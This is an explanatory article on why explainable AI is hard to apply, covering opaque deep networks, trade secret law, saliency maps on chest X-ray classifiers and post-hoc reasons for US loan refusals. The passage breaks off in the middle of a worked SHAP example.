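# Why explainable AI is hard to apply in practice: opaque deep networks, white-box alternatives and trade secrets

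## What explaining a model means, and what stands in the way

Explainable artificial intelligence is machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies use these systems to score loan applicants, read scans, rate defendants and select welfare claims for investigation. Laws, standards and company principles increasingly call for these institutions to explain the results. The people affected still seldom get an explanation they can rely on, and developers who produce explanations for their own use often cannot tell whether those explanations are right.

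### A loan model, simple and deep

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. A *model* is a formula or procedure that turns facts about an applicant into a prediction. Each of these facts, such as income or the number of unpaid bills, is a *feature*. A very simple model is a points score. In this invented example, applicants start with 40 points, gain 2 for every €1,000 of yearly income and lose 15 for every unpaid bill. The bank approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant with €30,000 a year and three unpaid bills scores 40 + 60 − 45 = 55, so the bank refuses the loan.

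The bank gets the 2 and the 15 by *training* the model. A program adjusts these numbers, called *weights*, until the model's predictions fit the records of which past borrowers repaid their loans.

A *deep neural network* can take in the same features, and training works on the same principle, but many layers of simple numerical units stand between the features and the prediction. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds them up, applies a fixed operation such as turning negative totals into zero, and passes the result on. Three layers in, a unit may respond to a mixture of income, age and unpaid bills that has no name, and the effect of one more unpaid bill depends on the applicant's other features. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) explains that the network forms its own internal rules from the data and that its parameters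 are "virtually incomprehensible for humans". Seeing every weight would therefore not help the bank understand a prediction.

### What counts as an explanation

The refused applicant wants an explanation of one decision, which researchers call a *local* explanation. A *global* explanation describes how the model behaves as a whole. For the points score, the formula provides both.

Local explanations come in several forms. A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its share in the output. If the average applicant earns €40,000 and has one unpaid bill, the average score is 105. The refused applicant scores 50 points below that, 20 because of income and 30 because of unpaid bills, so the bills account for 60% of the gap. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed the outcome. With one unpaid bill fewer, the applicant would have scored 70 points and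 been approved. Formally, for a model *f* and an applicant *x*, the counterfactual is the point *c* nearest to *x* for which *f(c)* differs from *f(x)*. An extra €2,500 of income would also have been enough for approval, so somebody has to decide whether that is a smaller change than paying off a bill.

A network has no fixed number of points per bill, so attribution takes more work. The usual method is to calculate a feature's *Shapley value*, a concept from cooperative game theory. This is how much the output changes when the feature is added to a group of other features, taken as a weighted average over all possible groups. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, so practical tools, of which SHAP is the best known, estimate the value. LIME, an alternative method, varies the input slightly many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs.

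SHAP and LIME both produce *post-hoc explanations*, in which a second method explains the model after training. The alternative is a *white-box model*, one simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. No sharp line separates white-box models from other models. The "expert systems" of the 1970s and after consisted of hand-written rules, but Beaudouin and colleagues recount that these rules grew so complex that users could no longer follow them.

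A good post-hoc explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the model computed, rather than merely plausible. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an explanation can never be perfectly faithful, since a perfect one would be equal to the model and could replace it. If an explanation is right nine times in ten, a loan applicant cannot know whether it is right in their case. She also argues that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs on quite different grounds. If unpaid bills cluster in certain districts, a rule about postcodes might reproduce most of the bank's refusals even though the model never used postcodes. An applicant who is told that they were refused because of their postcode would then have a plausible but false explanation.

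### Two kinds of black box and three obstacles

Rudin calls a function a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. A simple points score becomes a black box if a vendor keeps it on a private server, while a large neural network is a black box even if anyone may download it. Many commercial systems are both complicated and secret. The distinction matters because publishing the secret points score would solve the problem completely, but publishing the network would do very little to make it comprehensible.

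Deep networks are hard to explain, for the reasons above. White-box models avoid this problem, but they do not yet cover every task. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that many modern models, including large language models, have no known white-box design. Where such a design exists, how much accuracy it loses is disputed, and Rudin thinks it often loses none. Being able to read a model's rule also does not settle whether the rule is fair. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman recalls that students in England received exam grades from a simple algorithm that gave weight to their schools' past results. The rule favoured rich schools, and protests followed in cities around the country.

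The remaining obstacle is secrecy, which has a legal footing of its own.

### What makes a model a trade secret

*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) gave the EU its first common definition of a trade secret, as Dubey (2026) notes in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*. Under Article 2, information must meet all of these conditions:

- It is secret, in that people in the circles that normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it, either as a body or in the "precise configuration and assembly of its components".
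- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A trained loan model can meet these conditions for a trade secret fairly easily. Competitors do not know the weights, a rival who had them could sell the same scores without paying for the data or the training, and the owner can protect the file with passwords and confidentiality agreements. A training dataset may also qualify, even when many of its items are public, because the wording on configuration and assembly can be read to protect a particular selection.

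Patents and copyright fit less well. A patent owner must publish how the invention works, which gives the secret away. Copyright protects a particular expression, and it is unclear what counts as the expression in a model. According to *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024), the program code can have copyright but the mathematical method cannot, and the status of the weights is an open question. Even copyright in the code may give little protection against copying, because a competitor who reconstructs a model is unlikely to end up with the same code and so is unlikely to infringe, as *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) points out. Copyright also requires creativity, which a dataset may lack. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) draws on a 1991 US ruling that denied copyright to telephone directories to argue that scraping everything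 a program can reach on the internet is not a creative enough selection.

Trade secrecy became the default for algorithms and source code. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is popular partly because most companies simply assert secrecy, even over information that may not qualify, and receive considerable deference when they do.

According to a summary from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the lawful ways to acquire a trade secret under the Directive include independent discovery and the "observation, study or testing" of a product on public offer. A company that answers queries from the public therefore gives its competitors something to study, and detailed explanations give them more. Newman counts easier copying of proprietary models among the risks of explainability. A firm can have a commercial reason to explain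 less than its engineers are able to.

### Who asks for explanations, and why

The modern demand for explainable AI dates largely from 2016. That August, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, issued a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. DARPA was interested because soldiers would have to work with machines and know when to trust them. A 2017 progress briefing of the same title, by the agency's David Gunning, listed questions a user would want to ask, from "Why did you do that?" to "How do I correct an error?"

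The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the same year. It requires that people subject to automated decisions have access to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and courts have since had to work out what that phrase covers. The transparency principle of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, is softer. Its updated wording (OECD, 2024) calls for plain information on the factors and logic behind an output "where feasible and useful", which leaves a good deal of discretion to a company whose model is a deep network.

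One explanation of a model rarely serves everyone who needs one. Engineers want to find out why the model fails on certain inputs so they can fix it. A person affected by a decision wants grounds to contest it, or at least to know what to change before applying again. A regulator needs to check the whole model against the rules, and a court needs evidence, which in a serious case may mean source code, training data and logs. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a semi-autonomous car that does not slow down for a cyclist. An investigator needs a detailed record of the car's decision process, while the driver needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist.

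### What organisations do with explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) was the first study of how organisations use explanation methods. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, helped to produce it. The study drew on interviews with about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and they described what they hoped to get from them. The other thirty or so, from about twenty organisations, described what their employers had tried, in interviews lasting between half an hour and two hours.

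Feature attribution was the most common technique. Its most common audience was machine learning engineers, who used it to check a model before release. Nobody reported deploying a global explanation. One company in the study, anonymized as Organization A, computed Shapley values for lenders' credit models, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Risk analysts reviewed these figures, and loan officers and customer support staff had access to them. The lenders did not show them to applicants as the reasons for a decision, though Organization A hoped to do so eventually. An insurer tried to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium. The computation was too slow, and when the engineers let it finish, it mostly returned outliers that influenced everyone's premium.

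Interviewees gave some technical reasons for keeping explanations internal, such as slow computation and the risk of leaking private data. Another reason was that many organisations had never decided what an explanation was for. Organisations generally judged the quality of explanations by the opinion of domain experts, and Organization A preferred Shapley values to LIME partly because LIME's output clashed with human intuition. This tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model. If a model has picked up a spurious pattern, a faithful explanation ought to look odd to an expert.

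Most of the organisations that described their deployments belonged to the Partnership, so they were probably more interested in the subject than the average company. The interviews are also about seven years old. In another study from 2020, which Newman summarises, twenty designers at IBM also found that current techniques fell short of users' expectations, and they named protecting proprietary data as a competing goal.

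In a more recent survey, which Moshkovitz and colleagues published in July 2026, 34 of the 43 researchers and practitioners who replied had used post-hoc methods in a recent project. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Answer among the 34 users of post-hoc methods | Share |
|---|---|
| Goal: understanding patterns in data | 58.8% |
| Goal: enhancing trust | 58.8% |
| Goal: debugging and improving the model | 52.9% |
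| Goal: compliance with regulations | 8.8% |
| Intended audience included non-experts | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44.1% |
| Method helped moderately or significantly | 76.5% |

The compliance figure represents three people and needs to be read with care, because 70.6% of the group worked in academia and only 17.6% in industry, where most legal duties fall. The answers on quality are harder to discount. Nearly a quarter had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and respondents cited ease of implementation as a reason for choosing a method far more often than rigorous testing. Satisfaction was still high, but Rudin and her co-authors warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to reply, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misread.

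*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten industry practitioners and five academics who work on language processing, held between December 2023 and September 2024. Eleven of the fifteen considered the explanation methods they used insufficient for their goals. SHAP and LIME were the most common tools, and participants reported that the usual methods become infeasible on large language models because of the models' size. Some also said they could not work out what new rules such as the EU's AI Act required of them. The sample is small (the team had approached 94 experts), but the participants were specialists in this kind of work.

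Adoption inside companies has nevertheless grown. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how industry practitioners handle fairness, privacy, explainability and related matters. In studies from before 2022, practitioners mostly improvised their explanation work. Since 2023, they have more often described formal requirements and internal audits, and some now adapt SHAP and LIME to particular audiences. Most of this evidence comes from interviews with practitioners, since only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. Misuse has also persisted. A 2020 study in the review observed data scientists who trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model, and the review found the same pattern in studies from 2023 to 2025.

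## Chest X-ray classifiers: heat maps over a deep network

A chest X-ray classifier takes a digital X-ray and computes a score for each of several findings, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. If a score passes a threshold, the software flags that finding for the doctor. The leading classifiers are deep neural networks. They do about as well as radiologists on new images from the hospitals that supplied their training data, as Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) recount in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* The usual explanation of a score is a *saliency map*, a feature attribution that colours the areas of the image that contributed most to that score. Most research on these classifiers uses public images and published network designs, so complexity rather than secrecy makes them hard to explain.

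### From pixels to a score

Most of the studies below use DenseNet-121, a *convolutional* network. It applies the same small set of weights to every patch of the image, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. The responses form a grid called a *feature map*. The next layer uses further weights to combine such maps into new ones, and the grids get coarser and more numerous from layer to layer. In the version that Chapagai and colleagues trained, an image of 320 by 320 pixels ends up as 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells. The network averages each map to a single number, multiplies each average by its own weight, and adds the results and a constant to get the score for pneumonia.

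That last step has the same form as the bank's points score, but each weight applies to the average of a feature map, such as map 517, instead of to an item like an unpaid bill. A feature map responds to whatever mixture of patterns reduced the error in training.

Weights in the earlier layers are harder still to interpret, because their effect changes from image to image. Take an invented network with two pixels, whose brightnesses are *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two units:

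- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = max(0, 2*x*₂ − *x*₁)
- score *z* = 2*h*₁ + 5*h*₂

For an image with *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1, the units give 2 and 0, so the score is 4. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2. For an image with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3, the units give 0 and 5, so the score is 25, and brightening the same pixel by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.5. The weights are the same in both cases, but whether a bright first pixel counts for or against the disease depends on the rest of the image.

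In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used a DenseNet-121 with 6,963,081 parameters. Good practice for medical prediction models is to identify every feature and publish every coefficient, a level of transparency they call "fundamentally incompatible with deep learning".

### How software draws the map

The simplest saliency map uses the *gradient*, which is the rate at which the score changes as each pixel gets brighter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) writes it as ∂*S*/∂*x*, where *S* is the model's output and *x* is the image. Software computes the gradient by working backwards from the score, layer by layer, and multiplying the rates of change. In the first image of the two-pixel example, only *h*₁ is active, so the gradient is 2 for the first pixel and −2 for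 the second. Software usually ignores the sign and colours both pixels equally. The large weight of 5 doesn't affect the gradient because its unit is switched off for this image.

Gradients for single pixels tend to produce speckled pictures, so medical researchers more often use *Grad-CAM*, which works on the final feature maps. *CheXpert* (2019), which introduced a large dataset of chest X-rays, used it to show the areas most indicative of each finding. The method has four steps:

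1. Run the image through the network and keep the final feature maps, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on.
2. For each map *k*, compute the gradient of the score with respect to every cell *u* and take the average over all *N* cells: α*ₖ* = (1/*N*) Σ*ᵤ* ∂*z*/∂*Aₖ*(*u*).
3. In each cell, add up the maps with these weights and replace negative totals with zero: *L*(*u*) = max(0, Σ*ₖ* α*ₖAₖ*(*u*)).
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the X-ray and lay it over the image in colour.

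Suppose a network ends in two feature maps of four cells each, and its final weights are 3 and −2. The two maps below have averages of 2 and 1, so the score is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. Raising one cell of the first map by 1 raises the map's average by 0.25 and the score by 0.75, so α₁ = 0.75. The same calculation for the second map gives α₂ = −0.5.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.75 × map 1 − 0.5 × map 2 | Grad-CAM |
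|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Top right | 6 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The heat map is brightest at the top right. The fourth column adds up to 4, the score. Chapagai and colleagues point out that, apart from the constant, the sum equals the score for every network that ends with averaging and one layer of weights. Grad-CAM therefore spreads the score over the image and does not check it independently.

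The heat map also doesn't show what feature made the bright cell bright. The top right cell is bright because map 1 responded strongly there, but map 1 might respond to cloudy lung tissue, the edge of a rib or a metal marker. If the cell lies over a lung, a doctor will naturally assume that the network has detected disease. The evidence against the finding, in the top left cell, is missing from the heat map.

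### Hospital markers and other shortcuts

The metal marker comes from a real case. Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

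Part of the high score came from differences between the hospitals rather than from anything in the lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone would score 0.861. A network could easily apply this rule, since one that the team trained to recognise the hospital was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Researchers use the term *shortcut* for a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection to the disease.

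To test the explanation directly, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia made up 5% of every set, but the team varied each hospital's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia rate in training data, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

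The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on X-rays from elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the trend is hard to explain unless the network was relying on which hospital an X-ray came from.

Heat maps for the network that recognised hospitals highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but they were less helpful in showing what else the network relied on. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished emergency patients from ward patients at Mount Sinai without error. The team discovered why only by looking through the images. The emergency department's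 scanners came from a different manufacturer, and the archive stored their images with the colours inverted.

Developers made the same mistake during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical training set of the time. Its 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and its negative images came from the NIH, so any difference between the sources perfectly predicted the diagnosis. The resulting networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. When the researchers swapped the side markers between positive and negative images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by significantly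 more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and the researchers' department, the Allen School (2021) at the University of Washington, publicised it as a warning about misdiagnosis.

Cropping the images does not reliably remove shortcuts. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2021 study of COVID-19 and pneumonia images, cropped each image to the lungs and found that networks still learned cues specific to the data source. A heat map that highlights only the lungs is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the disease.

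### Testing the maps themselves

Adebayo and colleagues devised a simple test of whether a saliency map depends on the model. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, working from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a faithful map should change drastically.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works backward through the network and produces crisp pictures, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The maps barely changed when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard program that outlines objects in a picture without using a model. Some other methods had mixed results. The values in their maps changed sign almost at random, but a person could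 still make out the bird in the photograph.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues used photographs, digits and pictures of clothing, but in 2026 Chapagai and colleagues repeated the weight test on two chest X-ray networks, and Grad-CAM passed again. Passing shows only that the map depends on what the network learned.

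Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested instead whether the maps point to the disease. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays, and a separate group marked the same images as a human benchmark. Of seven saliency methods, Grad-CAM generally did best. The brightest point on its maps fell inside the correct outline 29.4% less often, on average, than the point chosen by the benchmark radiologists, and 65.9% less often for lung lesions. It beat the radiologists on two of the ten findings when scored by how much the whole marked area overlapped the correct outline.

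The most puzzling result was for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the heat map's brightest point lay on the device only 35.7% of the time. Either the network was using some other cue, or the map misrepresented a network that was working properly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know which. The problem is general, because checking whether a map is faithful requires knowing what the network computed, which is what the map was supposed to show.

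Some comparisons are more favorable to the maps. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists and found that, on one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched each other. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but a network that had found a shortcut inside the lungs might produce maps that match just as well.

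### Heat maps in front of clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical AI software, has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether this kind of review works. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants real cases of respiratory failure and asked them for the cause. Without AI, the participants were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps.

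The participants also saw models that the team had deliberately biased. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted bones outside the lungs, where age shows. The biased models cut participants' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Many clinicians followed the models' advice even though the heat maps correctly showed that something was wrong. This was a survey with no real patients, so clinicians might behave differently on a ward.

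Evidence from other kinds of scan is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, also from 2026, reported a more favourable result, with three radiologists improving from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM. However, they always read each scan first without the map and then with it, so the second look may account for much of the improvement.

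Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) named the heat map and the confidence level as the most essential information. Some also wanted to know why the AI had reached its conclusion, which a heat map cannot show.

Chapagai and colleagues ran the most direct test of the heat map as a safeguard. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on NIH images, then examined 303,768 decisions by each model on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flagged findings were false alarms, depending on the model and the site, so a reliable warning would have been valuable. For each heat map, they measured how strongly the colour was concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct flags from false ones.

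For the DenseNet at the NIH, the separation had an AUC of 0.484, no better than chance. The model's own confidence, measured by how far its score lay above the threshold, had an AUC of 0.646. Adding the heat map to a confidence-based detector never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. It made the DenseNet's detector worse in Hanoi, because false alarms had slightly more concentrated maps at the NIH but less concentrated ones in Hanoi. According to the researchers, the results were poor because a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest too. They tested only one way of summarising a map and involved no radiologists, so a skilled reader might still learn more from the maps.

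### Explanations in words

Newer medical models can explain their findings in writing. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) released a model from the chip maker NVIDIA that describes its steps as a radiologist would before listing abnormalities. The developers first trained it on examples of this reasoning, then rewarded it according to a list of abnormalities that software could check. A written explanation can at least include details that a heat map leaves out, such as whether a bright area is a tumour or an infection.

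However, the text is itself an output of the network and may not match the computation behind the diagnosis. In one experiment, *CheXthought* (2026) removed the image from the input, and every model tested still described disease every time. A reader who saw only the text could not have known that the X-ray was missing. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) criticises earlier work on medical reasoning models for improving the reasoning text without testing whether the answer depends on it.

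Fluent text may also be more persuasive than a heat map. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues gave 85 healthcare practitioners AI advice on chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation. Text explanations led to significant over-reliance on the AI, and adding saliency maps reduced that over-reliance.

### Validation or explanation

In 2021, the health AI researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues called explainability a false hope for decisions about individual patients. They argued that careful validation, on data from the developer's own hospital and from other hospitals, protects patients better. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a commentary published in *Science* that year, made a similar argument. A substantial proportion of the AI devices that the FDA has cleared or approved are black boxes, so requiring them to be explained would mean accepting post-hoc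 explanations.

By contrast, DeGrave and colleagues concluded from their COVID-19 study that explainable AI should be "a prerequisite to clinical deployment". *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also defends the field against its critics.

For decisions about one patient, the evidence favours Ghassemi's side. Heat maps did not help clinicians recover from biased advice, and the maps did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at a new hospital. Local testing can also find faults that are easy to repair. With thresholds set at the NIH, the DenseNet detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients well, so a hospital that tested the model on its own labelled images could fix most of this drop by moving the threshold.

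Validation also has a weakness, because it can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and position from X-rays at both familiar and new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a model can pass an external test partly by recognising men, which an explanation might reveal.

Saliency maps have been useful in this role, but only modestly. In the COVID-19 study, the first sign of a problem was the drop in performance at other hospitals. The maps then suggested the side markers as a cause, and the swapping experiment confirmed it. The maps of Zech and colleagues showed the metal token but not the inverted colours. Researchers can also look for shortcuts without heat maps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, tested whether image properties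 such as sharpness and contrast alone could separate positive from negative images. They could in a popular COVID-19 dataset, but three datasets curated by medical professionals showed no such shortcuts.

Ghassemi does not reject this use. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of one of her talks, concludes that explanations should help people audit AI systems for flaws and biases. The remaining disagreement is whether regulators should require explanations before a device reaches patients. If they required only heat maps, a developer could comply by using Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly change when the network's weights are random. If they required experiments like the marker swap, compliance would be harder and regulators would get better evidence.

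## Loan refusals in the United States: reasons computed after the decision

A US lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant reasons. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. A clerk could read the reasons directly from a points-based score of that era. Lenders that use complex models usually compute the reasons with a second program, after the model has produced its score.

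### What the notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice. A lender must tell an applicant the outcome within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses the loan, it must either state its reasons then or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

The reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If the model counted the age of the applicant's car against them, the notice has to name it, even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation of the regulation, but it considers more than four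 unlikely to be helpful.

The interpretation also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons from a scoring system. A lender may list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. These comparisons can produce different notices, both of which comply with the regulation. In the invented points score, the refused applicant fell below the average applicant on both income and unpaid bills, so a notice based on the first comparison would list both. Suppose that applicants who just reach 60 points average €25,000 in income and two unpaid bills. The refused applicant, with €30,000 and three bills, scores 10 points more than they do on income and 15 fewer on bills, so a notice based on the second comparison would list only the bills.

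### The circulars on complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to models so complex that lenders cannot identify why they refused a loan. The Bureau concluded that lenders may not use a model that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. It also warned in a note that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

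In September 2023 the Bureau added a circular about the sample forms in Regulation B, which give lenders a checklist of common reasons. According to the trade publication DS News, the Bureau told lenders that the checklist is not exhaustive and that ticking the closest reason does not satisfy the law if that reason is inaccurate. For example, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably need to give more detail than "purchasing history".

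The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, and includes them with dozens of other documents in its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation, and neither contains an exception for complicated models. The passages on specific reasons and on factors "actually scored" also come from the regulation and its official interpretation. The withdrawal mainly removed the Bureau's explicit warning that opacity is no excuse, along with its note on validating post-hoc explanations.

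The CFPB has since amended Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three changes that took effect on July 21, 2026, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. One change may still make accurate reasons more valuable. The old rule included an "effects test", which let applicants challenge a neutral-looking policy by showing its results for a protected group, without knowing how the model worked. An applicant who has to prove that a lender treated them differently because of their race needs evidence of what the model used. Two organisations sued in October to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which helps to represent them.

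### LIME: a points score for the neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). The method needs only the ability to submit applications to the model and read the scores, so it works with any model *f*. To explain the score of an applicant *x*, the software takes these steps:

1. Generate a large number of artificial applicants *z* by randomly changing the real applicant's features.
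2. Run them all through the model and record the scores *f(z)*.
3. Give each artificial applicant a weight that shrinks with distance from the real one, such as π(*z*) = exp(−*d*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²). Here *d* is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model *g*, which works like a points score, by minimising the weighted error Σ π(*z*)(*f(z)* − *g(z)*)².

The explanation consists of the points that *g* assigns to each feature. LIME usually limits *g* to a few features so that people can read it.

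The explanation depends on the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose a model ignores the first two unpaid bills, deducts 30 points for each further one, and deducts 25 points for every recent credit application. The applicant has three unpaid bills. If the neighbourhood covers two to four bills with equal weight, the fitted line passes through 0, −30 and −60. It falls by 30 points a bill, so unpaid bills rank above credit applications. If the neighbourhood covers zero to six bills, again with equal weight, the line falls by only about 21 points a bill, and credit applications rank first. Each line is the best straight-line fit to its neighbourhood. For data in tables, the LIME software's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, a convention unrelated to lending.

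### Shapley values and the missing feature

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of cooperation among the members of a group. Lundberg and Lee applied it to models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP. With *n* features, the credit for feature *i* is:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ*ₛ* [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

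The sum runs over every group *S* of features that does not include *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known, so the last bracket is the change in output when *i* is added. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The features' credits add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output, a property called *completeness*.

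The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be unknown. Most models cannot run with a missing value, so the software fills in values and averages the results. It can take those values from any other applicants or only from those who share this applicant's known features.

A hypothetical model of default risk uses only feature 1 and outputs its value. Feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1, as might happen if two credit bureaus reported the same debt. Both features average 0, and both equal 1 for the applicant.

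| Known features | Output, filling in independently | Output, filling in from the known feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

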